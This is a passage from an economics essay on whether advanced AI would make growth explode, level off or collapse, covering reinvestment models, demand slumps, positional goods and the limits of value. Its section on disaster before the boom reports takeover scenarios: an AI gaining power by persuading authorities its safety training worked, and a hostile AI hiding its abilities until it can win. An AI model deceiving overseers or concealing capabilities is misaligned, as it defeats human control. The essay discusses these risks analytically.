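In the earlier robot economy, each robot makes half a robot's worth of goods each year, a tenth of the robots wear out, and the owners reinvest half of output, so the economy grows by 15% a year. After ten years output is four times as large, and the owners decide to reinvest less.

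| Share reinvested | Consumption straight after the change | Growth from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 100 | 15% |
| 30% | 140 | 5% |
| 20% | 160 | 0% |
| 10% | 180 | −5% |

At 20%, growth stops, but the owners keep the fourfold increase in output and can consume 60% more immediately. An economy could easily have one large jump in output and then level off.

Improving technology makes it harder to keep output at a fixed level. If each robot's output rises by 20% a year, total output rises by 20% even when the number of robots stays the same. If the owners stop reinvesting, they lose only a tenth of their robots each year, and output still grows by 8%. To keep output level, they would have to switch robots off, which again means cutting hours of use. They would do so only if they placed almost no value on extra consumption. Trammell and Korinek allowed for this exception when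 they argued that lower saving would not stop growth from accelerating.

### Writers who think growth should end

Post-growth economists want rich countries to stop treating GDP growth as a goal. Those who write about AI want societies to decide how much is enough, partly because they fear that growth will otherwise continue. Most of them don't predict that people will soon be satisfied.

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) sets out a thought experiment in which engineers have learned to make machines follow their programmed goals, and superintelligent machines run companies in a market with few rules. Companies grow mainly by reinvesting the earnings left after they pay wages, owners and taxes and replace worn-out equipment. Those that keep the most earnings outgrow the rest, whether or not anyone intends this. Wages fall to the minimum people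 need to survive and work. Payments to owners fall towards zero, because a company with no owners to pay can expand faster. Households are too poor to buy much, so companies mostly sell to one another so that they can expand further.

GDP could keep rising in this world, for example through trade in online services, without helping people. Pueyo also argues that a tiny share of an enormous GDP would not necessarily make everyone rich, because it might not buy enough to eat if growth was mostly virtual and food stayed scarce.

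Pueyo predicts that growth may continue after it has stopped benefiting anyone, and thinks people should move to an economy based on sufficiency and cooperation before that happens. The scenario is deliberately extreme and leaves out governments that might step in. Pueyo also admits that even if every company tries to grow, total output may not grow as fast as possible. But if selection between companies works as described, people's contentment would not be enough to end growth, because the companies don't need anyone to want their products.

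O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth will also pursue growth, at people's expense. They mostly assert this link rather than demonstrate it. Companies train AI systems to do particular tasks well, not to raise GDP. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that companies competing for profit will build and use AI in ways that increase sales.

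They make no forecast of their own and call AI's effect on GDP extremely uncertain. They worry that abundance could lead to "hyper-materialism", in which consumption becomes a substitute for purpose. They also expect a rebound effect, in which people use efficient machines more because these machines are cheaper to run. Hours of use would then rise with productivity instead of falling.

Their remedies are therefore political. They propose satisficing, which means meeting several needs at once without pushing any single goal to the extreme. They also propose capping the use of energy and materials and having communities decide by democratic deliberation how much is enough.

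Leisure may not appeal to everyone either. O'Neill and colleagues, who recall Keynes's fear that mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose", compared job satisfaction with exposure to automation in 417 occupations. In estimates from 2013, the jobs most exposed to automation were less satisfying. In estimates from 2023, this pattern had weakened or even reversed, because AI could now do parts of the work of teachers and therapists. People who enjoy their jobs may want to keep them even when they don't need the money. O'Neill and colleagues suggest guaranteeing socially useful jobs instead of just paying everyone an income.

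Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes judging an economy by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to live well, within social and environmental limits. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do a large share of valuable mental work. Prices, profits and GDP remain useful as partial signals. On this theory, a country that used AI to shorten working hours and free time for relationships could be making progress even as its output fell, while a country with the same AI and a higher GDP could be getting worse.

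The theory is a standard for judging outcomes and does not predict which one will happen. Ruan also observes that AI systems can learn to create the wants they then satisfy, which is a reason to doubt that people will stop wanting more. Pueyo makes a similar point about advertising, citing evidence that it leads people to consume more and work longer. If persuasion improves along with production, people may never feel they have enough.

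In *We Already Live in a Degrowth World*, Naudé (2023) disputes that growth should end. He argues that Western countries have had something close to degrowth since the 1970s, with growth, business start-ups and research productivity all in decline. He thinks this has produced a zero-sum society, where one group can gain only at another's expense. But nobody chose that slowdown, and most people living through it still wanted more, whereas people who had all they wanted would have less to fight over.

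Naudé also doubts that an economy without growth could keep producing new technology, and this objection is harder to answer. Research needs laboratories, computer chips and electricity. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a fixed research budget buys less progress each year, unless machines make research much cheaper. In the postmaterialist scenario, someone would have to keep paying for better technology even though society had little use for more output. The desire for better medicine might be reason enough, but it would advance some technologies much more than others.

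### A minority that never has enough

Even if nearly everyone became content, a few people, companies, governments or machines might not. Suppose contented people own 99% of the economy and keep their output constant, while expansionists own the other 1% and reinvest enough to increase theirs by 15% a year. Suppose also that prices and technology don't change.

| Year | Output of the contented | Output of the expansionists | Growth of the whole economy |
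|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 0.15% |
| 10 | 99 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 99 | 16 | 2.1% |
| 30 | 99 | 66 | 6.0% |
| 40 | 99 | 268 | 11.0% |
| 50 | 99 | 1,084 | 13.7% |

The expansionists overtake everyone else after 33 years. If they started with a millionth of the economy, it would take them about a century. Total growth accelerates throughout because the fast-growing group becomes a larger share of the economy, even though neither group's growth rate changes. For the first decade or two, the economy would appear to have almost stopped growing.

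Even if expansionists had contented children, as Inglehart's theory would suggest, their wealth would grow almost as fast. If half of it passed to contented heirs every 30 years, their growth would drop from 15% to about 12%. Companies and machines might lose less, since they have no children with different tastes and can keep the same aim indefinitely. Governments would still fear falling behind their neighbours.

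The minority does need land, ore and energy, and contented people may own most of them. Those owners might sell cheaply because they have little use for the resources, or refuse to sell at any price because extra money would do nothing for them. Either way, most people's consumption would stay the same, so explosive growth in world output could occur mainly in the accounts of a few owners.

A contented majority could also use the law to restrain the expansionists. Caps on energy and materials like those O'Neill and colleagues propose would stop them, and heavy taxes on reinvestment would slow them. Pueyo would go further and change which companies succeed, by having customers and governments favour those that score well on a public record of their social and environmental conduct. Any of these measures would have to cover nearly the whole world and last indefinitely. If countries with 99%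 of world output adopted a cap and the rest refused, output could still grow as it does in the table.

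## The case that the economy could shrink while machines advance

Output could also stall or shrink even if people want more of it. AI might cause a disaster before most companies have learned to use it, or take away the wages people need to buy what machines make. It might also leave people with a ruined economy while machines go on producing for one another.

### Disaster before the boom

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that economic growth is a poor guide to how far AI has come. He thinks the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, matters more. Advances in AI would cause both this loss of influence and faster growth. But different advances might cause each, with different delays, so there is little reason to expect both to happen at the same time.

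AI could easily gain political power before it speeds up economic growth. To raise world output a great deal, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established rivals. Gaining political power might take only one very capable system. Kokotajlo imagines one that costs a million dollars a day to run and acts as the power behind a political faction. Its running costs would be about three millionths of world output, too little to show up in GDP. Such a system might not have to seize power if it could persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Rival superpowers could also hold growth back by keeping their best AI off the market.

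Kokotajlo draws a historical parallel with European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison, and growth did eventually accelerate, so the parallel supports at most a delay in acceleration. He also accepts that the point of no return could come years after growth speeds up.

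The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the same issue in late 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. That would mean several years of growth at about 19% a year before growth reached 100%. He reasoned that somebody can usually build a slightly worse version of a powerful technology a little earlier, and that the worse version is already worth a lot. He still saw about a one-in-three chance of a sudden change.

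Yudkowsky's main forecast was that growth would stay at around 5% a year until AI killed everyone. He thought regulators would keep useful but imperfect AI out of the economy, and gave self-driving cars as an example. He also thought a hostile AI might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win. More fundamentally, he expected AI's abilities to jump, arguing that chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI companies look for every improvement that makes their products more useful.

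That reply works well for products on sale, but less well for systems that a company uses only in its own laboratory. Ordinary growth in the meantime can't settle the argument, because Yudkowsky's forecast and a forecast of slow technical progress both predict it.

On this route, output stays on its usual path for longer than one would expect from the technology. If machines then take over and keep building, growth accelerates late and abruptly. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, it goes from 3% to 300% a year with no intermediate period at 30%. Speed alone therefore only delays the acceleration. To prevent it, the disaster would have to stop the machines as well as the people.

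### Falling wages and unsold goods

The demand argument reached a wide audience through *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a scenario by the investment newsletter CitriniResearch, written as if in June 2028. In the scenario, American unemployment has passed 10%. Companies have laid off office workers and spent the savings on AI, which lets them lay off more. The workers spend less, so companies that sell to them lose revenue and buy still more AI to protect their profits. CitriniResearch calls this a loop "with no natural brake", but presents it as a scenario rather than a prediction.

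Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model a similar chain formally. Workers start with 60 of every 100 units of income and spend all of it, while the owners of machines receive the other 40. AI then takes over more tasks, and the owners' share rises to 43%. Rich people save most of any extra income. If output stayed at 100, owners in the simplest version of the model, where investment is fixed, would spend barely more than 40 of their 43 units, and almost 3 units would go unsold.

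Firms then cut production and lay off workers, who spend less, so firms cut production again. Output stops falling at 93, when the owners' 43% share is worth 40, the amount they spend. The result is the same if investment can change, because better machines make investment more attractive, weak sales make it less attractive, and in this model the two effects cancel out.

| | Workers' income | Owners' income | Output |
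|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advance in AI | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Afterwards, if the central bank does not respond | 53 | 40 | 93 |
| Afterwards, if it maintains full employment | 63 | 47 | 110 |

The same technology can therefore lower output by 7% or raise it by 10%. Here, not responding means that the central bank keeps the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, unchanged. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, and they call their choice of numbers highly speculative.

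Firms might keep automating even if they saw the slump coming. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why with a model of competing firms. In its illustrative case, a worker costs 100 and an AI system that does the same job costs 30. Replacing the worker saves the firm 70, but the industry loses 35 in spending. With ten equal firms, the one that automates bears only 3.5 of that loss, and its rivals bear the rest. Since every firm faces the same incentive, they automate nearly twice as much as would be best for their combined profits.

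This explains why foresight may not stop the layoffs, but it does not show that GDP would shrink. In the basic model, firms produce the same amount whether people or machines do the work, so weaker demand lowers prices and profits but not real output.

*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay by the economist Alex Imas, describes a much larger fall. It begins with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten of each. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no income, so the island sells only 200 items, although its machines could produce 10,000.

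Imas then puts numbers on a less extreme economy. People spend a baseline amount whatever they earn. On top of that, workers spend 90% of their income and owners spend 20%. If output consists only of what people consume, it equals baseline spending divided by the share of income that people don't spend. Labour receives 60% of income at first, so people spend

0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 20% = 62%

and output is 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100. AI then cuts labour's share to 5%, which lowers the figure of 62% to 23.5%. Prices fall by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so the baseline rises only from 38 to 40. Output is now 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52.

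The result depends heavily on that small rise in the baseline. If cheaper goods led people to double the baseline to 76, output would be 99, almost unchanged. New products could have this effect, such as the AI companions and life-extending treatments Imas mentions. He concludes that AI probably won't make the economy shrink, though weak demand could make growth slower than most forecasts suggest.

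### What could replace the lost demand

CitriniResearch describes "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), a reply from the trading firm Citadel Securities, points out that output always equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If measured output is rising, somebody must be buying it or adding it to their inventories. This is a sound objection to Ghost GDP, but it doesn't rule out the slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model, where output and spending fall together.

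Citadel Securities also argues that a lasting contraction would require AI to replace nearly all labour, with little new investment and no help from governments. It adds that replacement would be limited because it takes computing power, whose price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. But Fornaro and Wolf get a slump from a shift of only 3 percentage points in the owners' share. Their result requires a central bank that does nothing, though central banks usually respond to high unemployment.

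That response could be difficult. At first, real wages may have to fall before firms will employ everyone. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices would have to rise instead, and the central bank would face high inflation and a weak labour market at the same time. Later, workers' low spending might require an interest rate below zero, which central banks find hard to achieve. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest that governments also subsidise jobs or cut taxes on labour.

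Governments can also replace the income directly. O'Neill and colleagues propose a wealth tax and a basic income, partly to sustain demand. Imas prefers a public fund that owns shares in companies and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska does with its oil money. If dividends brought workers' share of income back to 60%, and workers spent the dividends as freely as wages, the formula above would give an output of 105.

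Investment matters most for explosive growth. When Imas adds investment to the example, it must rise from 15% of output to more than half to keep output at 100. Imas considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects, and without them output drops to about 37. Yet the owners in the robot economy described earlier reinvest half of its output. They earn about 40% a year after wear and tear, so they don't need low interest rates to make investing worthwhile.

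Trammell and Korinek note that people who live on wages save less than people who live on capital, so automation could raise saving by shifting income from wages to capital. More saving speeds up growth in their models because all saving becomes new equipment. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a similar shift of income causes a slump. The outcome depends on whether owners find enough worthwhile things to build. Fornaro and Wolf acknowledge that AI might increase demand if it sped up science, because people who expect rapid growth invest and consume more. A technological singularity would be an extreme case of faster science, so a demand slump seems more likely with moderately good automation than with machines that can improve and copy themselves.

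For now, spending on AI is adding to demand. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that the major AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to investment in 2025, which pushed up prices for memory chips and other inputs.

Too little saving could also shrink the economy. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people's savings from their wages pay for the next generation's equipment. Longer-lasting software first raises demand for programmers, then makes most of them unnecessary. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and later settles 4.2% below its starting point, because wages fall by 25% and the stock of equipment by 65%. This takes generations, which leaves time for a government to save on people's behalf. If people save a much larger share of their wages, they end up permanently better off.

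How long a demand slump lasts depends mostly on policy. If central banks and governments replace the lost spending, the slump is temporary. If they never do, output could stay low permanently, but wages can't fall below zero. Extending Fornaro and Wolf's arithmetic to full automation gives an output of 40, all of which goes to owners. After that, growth depends on what the owners want to buy and build. Better machines therefore don't always raise output, but weak demand would probably only delay an acceleration unless the owners also had all they wanted.

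### Machines that trade with one another

War could cut output much faster than weak demand could, but economies can recover from war if people keep their skills. By the mid-1950s, West Germany and Japan were producing more than before the Second World War. An automated economy might recover even sooner. If output doubled every two years, a war that destroyed half the economy would set it back by about two years. Recovery would take longer if the war destroyed the few factories that make an essential part, such as advanced chips.

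Some disasters would leave no survivors to rebuild the economy. Kokotajlo suggests that causing an existential catastrophe may be easier than speeding up the world economy, since dozens of actors could already do the first and none can do the second.

If people lost control of AI, the human economy could shrink permanently while a machine economy grew. For example, the human economy might start at 100 and shrink by 10% a year as machines take over its land and power stations, while the machine economy starts at 1 and doubles every year.

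| Year | Human economy | Machine economy | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 3 | 73 | 8 | 81 |
| 6 | 53 | 64 | 117 |
| 10 | 35 | 1,024 | 1,059 |

Statistics covering only the human economy would show a permanent depression, while the combined total for humans and machines would fall for three years and then grow explosively.

Whether the machines' output counts as growth depends partly on who owns them. Suppose a company's automated mine sells $10 million of ore to a steelworks. The steelworks sells $25 million of steel to a robot factory, which sells $60 million of robots back to the mine. Sales total $95 million, but GDP includes only the $60 million of robots, because their price already includes the ore and the steel. National accounts treat the robots as investment, so GDP rises if the factory makes more of them each year, even if consumers get nothing. If the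 new robots only replace worn-out ones, GDP is still $60 million, but output minus wear and tear is zero.

Machines that belonged to no person, company or government would probably fall outside the national accounts. Statisticians already make a similar distinction with fish, whose growth counts as output on a fish farm but not in the open ocean.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that GDP would still be a usable measure after human extinction if there were some way to put a dollar value on what the AIs built for their own purposes. If all the buyers were machines, though, the spending shares used to calculate real GDP would reflect the machines' goals, and a high growth rate would mean only that they were getting more of whatever they pursued. Growth measured this way could accelerate as the models of robots building robots predict, but nobody would benefit unless the machines had experiences that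 mattered.

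## The case that value moves to things that stay scarce

Even if machines could make every ordinary product for almost nothing, some things would still be scarce. Nobody can paint another Vermeer, a coast has room for only so many houses, and a race has one winner. Economic value could therefore remain, since it depends on what minds want and can't all have, but this doesn't establish that the economy would keep growing.

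### Whether money would become obsolete

In the 2012 post *Will Corporations Prevent the Singularity?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel predicted that large companies would resist a singularity because they exist to maximise shareholder value, and shares would mean little in a world without money or scarcity. He suspected that money matters so much only because material goods are scarce, and thought that money and exchange would become "less relevant" once technology removed most of that scarcity. In a comment below the post, he imagined companies realising that technology might make money obsolete.

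The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied six days later in *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money*, which named three things that would probably keep their economic value. The first was intelligent matter, currently human brains. Engineers might make enormous amounts of it, but the supply would always be finite, and some people would want to increase their own intelligence without limit. The second was influence over public policy, such as rules about the goals of superintelligent machines. The third was land on Earth. Hibbard added that usable energy, some chemical elements and historical artefacts such as Vermeer paintings might also be scarce.

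One of Goertzel's readers expected people to want more as they became able to do more. If energy were plentiful, the reader would want to send a spaceship to Alpha Centauri, and a neighbour might want to build a floating Disneyland.

Hibbard's list shows that people would still have reasons to trade, but Goertzel's milder claim could also be right. Someone with free food, housing and medicine might need money only for scarce things such as a sea view, and might go months without thinking about money.

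### The subjective theory of value

Hibbard's reply fits the subjective theory of value, which most economists have accepted since the late nineteenth century. On this theory, a good is valuable because people want it, whatever labour or materials went into it. A football shirt signed by a famous player costs far more than the same shirt unsigned, although the ink costs almost nothing. Air is free because everyone already has enough of it.

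A good keeps a price as long as somebody wants more of it than there is, even when other goods become abundant. If anything, their abundance makes the scarce good more expensive, as abundant food did with string quartets in Trammell and Jones's example.

However, a price is only a ratio. If a seaside plot costs as much as ten cars one year and a thousand cars a few years later, the plot may be no more pleasant than before, and cars may just have become cheaper. The theory explains why people would keep trading, but it doesn't imply that the total value of what they have would rise.

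### Beaches, diplomas and first prizes

In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, the economist Fred Hirsch argued that no amount of growth could satisfy everyone's desire for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. He called such things positional goods.

The term has since changed its meaning. According to *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025), Hirsch meant any scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, including beautiful landscapes and old paintings. Economists now mostly follow Robert Frank, who uses the term for goods that people value by comparison with what others have. A beach is positional in Hirsch's sense even if its owner only likes swimming, and everyone could gain if more beaches could be built. A first prize is positional in Frank's narrower sense because it would be worth nothing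 if organisers gave one to every runner.

Hirsch described three things that can happen when more people want a good whose supply is fixed. They may crowd it, as when families move to a suburb to be near the countryside and the next suburb cuts them off from it. They may bid up its price, so that the richest get it. Or they may have to do more to qualify for it, as when applicants for the same few senior jobs spend more and more years in education. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of the book, compares this to a circus crowd where one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone else does too.

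Hirsch expected growth to bring frustration as people spent more of their effort on such contests. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, finds this too gloomy. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, attacked the idea that growth is only rising prices for positional goods. That idea would be wrong, but Hirsch also described a material economy in which output can keep increasing. Econlib's *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality* shows how material output can grow while positional goods stay scarce. The average American house may now stand in a better area than most prosperous neighbourhoods of a century ago, but the number of top locations is the same, and they have become disproportionately expensive.

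### The demand for human-made goods

Human contact may stay scarce as well. In the April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move towards a "relational sector", where the person who provides a good or service is part of its value. This sector would include teachers, nurses, therapists, craft workers and live performers. Imas begins with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

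Broader evidence comes from how spending changes as people get richer. Imas cites research by Diego Comin and two colleagues, who estimate that rising incomes account for over 75% of past shifts between sectors, such as the move from farming to services, and that changes in relative prices account for the rest. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also reports that relational work already employs nearly 50 million Americans.

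People also pay for exclusivity. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, asked participants for the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt. When the experimenters announced that they would bar some people at random from buying one, the others offered nearly 50% more. (Imas writes in his essay that willingness to pay roughly doubled.) Part of the appeal is apparently having what others want but cannot get. In another experiment, with art prints, participants did not pay extra if they knew that the people who might miss out wanted the print less than they did.

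In later work with Graelin Mandel, Imas found that people valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21% more. He thinks people regard anything an AI makes as reproducible, however few copies exist.

An experiment with computer games had a different result. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann 2026), amateurs and creative professionals designed small games with help from an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others alone. Buyers in the first study offered an average of 47 cents to play the AI's games and 37 cents to play the amateurs'. Professionals did better than amateurs but worse than the AI. Telling buyers who had designed each game made no clear difference to the AI's advantage, which was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them.

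The two results are compatible, because a one-minute game that anyone can copy offers neither exclusivity nor a relationship with its maker. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that their finding may not extend to music and books, where a few stars dominate, or to markets where buyers know the producers. But it does suggest that a "human-made" label is worth little by itself. In the *Struggle Premium* (2026) survey, 72.9% of people said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they didn't have to spend any money to say so.

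A premium for human work also requires buyers to know which work is human. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which about 11,000 people judged whether 50 pictures were human-made or AI-generated. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. Even among those who most disliked AI art, at least a third chose an AI-generated favourite and believed a human had made it. Without reliable proof of origin, much of the premium that people mean to pay human artists could go to AI-generated work.

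Trammell doubts that human-made goods will dominate spending in the long run. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of people's spending, mostly because people invented other things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up only 1.1% of American GDP. Trammell also points out that a concert takes up an evening, so listeners give up more to attend as the machine-made alternatives improve.

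Imas replies that he is claiming only that relational work will remain a substantial part of the economy, even if workers' total share of income falls. His category is also much broader than singing and includes jobs like nursing and teaching. But people pay nurses and teachers today partly because no machine can do the job, so current spending doesn't show how many would choose a human nurse over an equally good robot.

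If Imas is right, an economy with rich machine owners is less likely to suffer the demand slump he described in his earlier essay, because the desire for exclusive things is hard to satisfy. This holds only if the owners spend on services. If they bid against one another for old paintings, the money passes from owner to owner and creates almost no jobs.

### Rising prices without growth

Suppose the price of a painting rises from $10 million to $100 million. Its owner is richer, but there is still only one painting. In Trammell's formula, the painting adds nothing to real growth, however large its share of spending, because its quantity hasn't changed. GDP leaves out the sale of an existing painting, except for the dealer's commission, because nobody has produced anything new. Rent on a beach house counts in GDP, but if the rent rises tenfold and the house stays the same, real GDP doesn't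 change.

Spending shares must add up to one, so when beaches and concerts by famous people take a larger share, the Baumol effect lowers growth.

Trammell's essay for Forethought includes a formula for tastes that shows how far this can go:

utility = 10(1 − e^(−*M*)) + (1 − e^(−*F*))

*M* is the quantity of machine-made goods per person, *F* is the quantity of some fixed good, such as human performances, and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten points of utility and the fixed good at most one, so these people don't place an especially high value on human performances. Suppose each person always has one unit of the fixed good, and machine-made goods start at one unit and grow by 30% a year.

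| Year | Machine-made goods per person | Price of the fixed good, in machine-made goods | Share of spending on machine-made goods | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 91% | 27% |
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 82% | 25% |
| 6 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 51% | 15% |
| 8 | 8.2 | 128 | 6% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 13.8 | 36,000 | 0.04% | 0.01% |

Within ten years, the fixed good's price rises more than 300,000-fold and real GDP growth almost stops, with GDP levelling off at about four times its starting level. If machine output then began to grow by 300% a year instead of 30%, GDP growth would rise only to about 0.1%. Unlike a slow task in production, the fixed good does not limit factory output. GDP growth slows because people come to place almost no value on the additional output.

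Growth falls so quickly in this example because people soon have nearly all the machine-made goods they can enjoy. Trammell expects new inventions to keep raising that limit, which would keep spending on machine-made goods high. The example therefore shows that soaring prices for scarce things aren't evidence of a growing economy, but it doesn't show that growth will end this way.

### Scarce things that can still multiply

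A good can be scarce even if its supply can grow, and Hibbard's list mixes such goods with ones whose supply is fixed. Intelligent matter would be scarce as long as somebody wanted more of it, but factories could make more every year. If people spent half their money on it and its quantity doubled every year, it would add 50 percentage points to real growth. Land on Earth would add almost nothing because its supply is nearly fixed.

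Human services fall in between. The United States has about 160 million workers, and if all of them moved into the relational sector, that sector's workforce would roughly triple. If the move took 20 years, the workforce would grow about 6% a year. After that, the sector could grow only if the population grew, people worked longer hours, or each hour of care or teaching improved.

New experiences can also add real value. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) reports that a record 159 million people attended Live Nation's shows in 2025, bringing its revenue above $25 billion, while the price of live events kept rising. Only the extra attendance counts as growth, not the higher prices. This market is still tiny, since $25 billion is about 0.02% of world output. But people can invent any number of songs, games or festivals, and a new one can please its audience without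 taking anything from anyone else.

Competition for status is different, because nobody can move up a ranking without pushing someone else down. If everyone spends twice as much on impressing the neighbours, the order stays the same. But people can make more room at the top by creating more rankings. In *At least you're likable*, a reply to Imas, Willemyns argues that a world where human presence is the scarce good need not have a single ranking. A town with a chess club, a choir and a gardening show can have three different winners. This helps only if people care more about those contests than about who is richest.

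Some contests raise real GDP even though they may benefit nobody. Trammell mentions military equipment, legal services and marketing, where the goal is to have more than a rival. If two countries each spent 20% of their output on weapons and doubled the quantity every year, weapons alone would add 20 percentage points to annual growth without necessarily making either country safer.

Rich people can also compete by owning productive assets, such as companies, or by trying to be the wealthiest. Trammell expects wealth to concentrate among those who compete this way. They would have a reason to keep reinvesting long after they had everything they wanted to consume, so rivalry over status could prolong a growth explosion.

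### Buyers who are not human

Beaches and Vermeers are expensive because of human tastes. An AI system that bought things for its own purposes might have no use for either and buy computing power and energy instead. Factories and power stations can supply more of both, so its spending would stay on goods whose quantities grow quickly, and real GDP could keep growing fast until physical resources ran short. It would still need land for solar panels, but desert might do as well as land by the sea.

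Human buyers could have a similar effect if they wanted to create new minds. Trammell considers a utilitarian who values every happy artificial mind equally, however many already exist. That person would always have something worth buying, because they could keep turning machines into minds after losing interest in further personal consumption. If the new minds had their own money, they would become buyers too, and many more buyers might then bid for whatever was in fixed supply.

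Very long-lived minds might also pay for novelty. One of Goertzel's readers recalled that in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, such minds trade in new experiences to escape stagnation. Copying an old experience would not help a mind that had already had it, so growth would depend on how fast the minds could invent new ones. If they got better at inventing as they became more intelligent, growth could accelerate. But minds that cared mainly about outranking one another could not all succeed, however intelligent they became.

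## Whether the value people can place on things has a limit

Minds that kept inventing new experiences could sustain growth only if those experiences could keep getting better. Matter and energy are finite, but the value of intangible things such as experiences and ideas has no obvious maximum. In September 2009 the economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan argued on their blogs about whether it has one.

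### Atoms and virtual worlds

Hanson had written that growth at today's rates couldn't last another ten thousand years, because people would eventually learn everything useful about arranging atoms and the speed of light limits how many more atoms they can reach. This baffled Caplan, who wrote in a post for Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter." He asked why an economy couldn't grow by 1% or even 10% a year forever inside simulations once virtual reality worked well. He didn't expect computing power to run short either, since hardly anyone would care whether a virtual world was accurate at the microscopic level.

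Hanson replied with a calculation in *Limits To Growth*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He assumed about ten billion people, living on average at twenty times subsistence, and a world economy that doubles every 15 years. In ten thousand years, the economy would double 667 times and grow by a factor of 10^200. But our galaxy, which holds most of the matter within a million light years, has only about 10^70 atoms. Each atom would have to support 10^130 of today's world economies, equivalent to 10^140 people living as well as people do now, or one person living 10^140 times as well.

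Packing that many people into an atom seems physically impossible. Caplan's argument about virtual worlds instead supports the other option, in which a few people live unimaginably well.

### The dice

Hanson tested that option with a gamble. Suppose a person on a subsistence income can either move to today's average living standard, twenty times higher, for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice. If every die shows a 1, they get a living standard 10^140 times subsistence. Otherwise they stay at subsistence.

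Which is better depends on how much people value extra income. Hanson assumed that utility is the square root of income, so that four times the income gives twice the utility. If subsistence counts as 1, the expected gains are

certain improvement: √20 − 1 ≈ 3.5

dice: √(10^140) ÷ 10^69 = 10^70 ÷ 10^69 = 10

This person should roll the dice, despite being practically certain to lose. Hanson thinks no human would want to, because no experience is good enough to justify giving up a large, certain improvement for such a tiny chance of having that experience. Even if utility rises only with the fourth root of income, the person should be willing to roll about 35 dice.

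The argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of dice depends heavily on the formula. In his 1998 essay on investment, Hanson used a value for *a* of about 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. Every doubling of income then adds the same amount of utility, so an income of 10^140 times subsistence is worth only about 108 times as much as the twentyfold improvement. The person should roll two dice but not three, which doesn't seem absurd.

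Hanson's later version avoids this problem by applying the growth rate to utility itself. *Limits of Imagination*, also on Overcoming Bias, responds to the claim that the quality of life in virtual reality could grow by 4% a year forever because imagination is infinite. At that rate, it would improve a billionfold every 529 years. Someone who valued the future designs that much would accept a gamble with a one-in-two-billion chance of getting the virtual world of 529 years later, and otherwise a life half as good as their present one. Hanson considers a civilisation that has already spent a million years searching for the best designs, for which it would be strange if improvements were still worth that kind of risk.

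Caplan tried again on Econlib, imagining a universe with one person and one virtual reality machine, in which anything the person thinks of happens. He suggested that this person's standard of living would be infinitely higher than ours. Hanson asked in return whether the person would give up half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of playing god, or live on half their income for most of their life in exchange for an arbitrarily short time in the machine. If they would refuse once the chance or the time became small enough, the value of being a god is finite.

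One of Caplan's readers noted that satisfying infinitely many wishes need not produce infinite utility. If the first wish is worth 1 point, the second half a point, the third a quarter and so on, the total never exceeds 2. Trammell's models similarly limit the utility of each good, but total utility can still rise as new goods appear.

### A galaxy of perfect years

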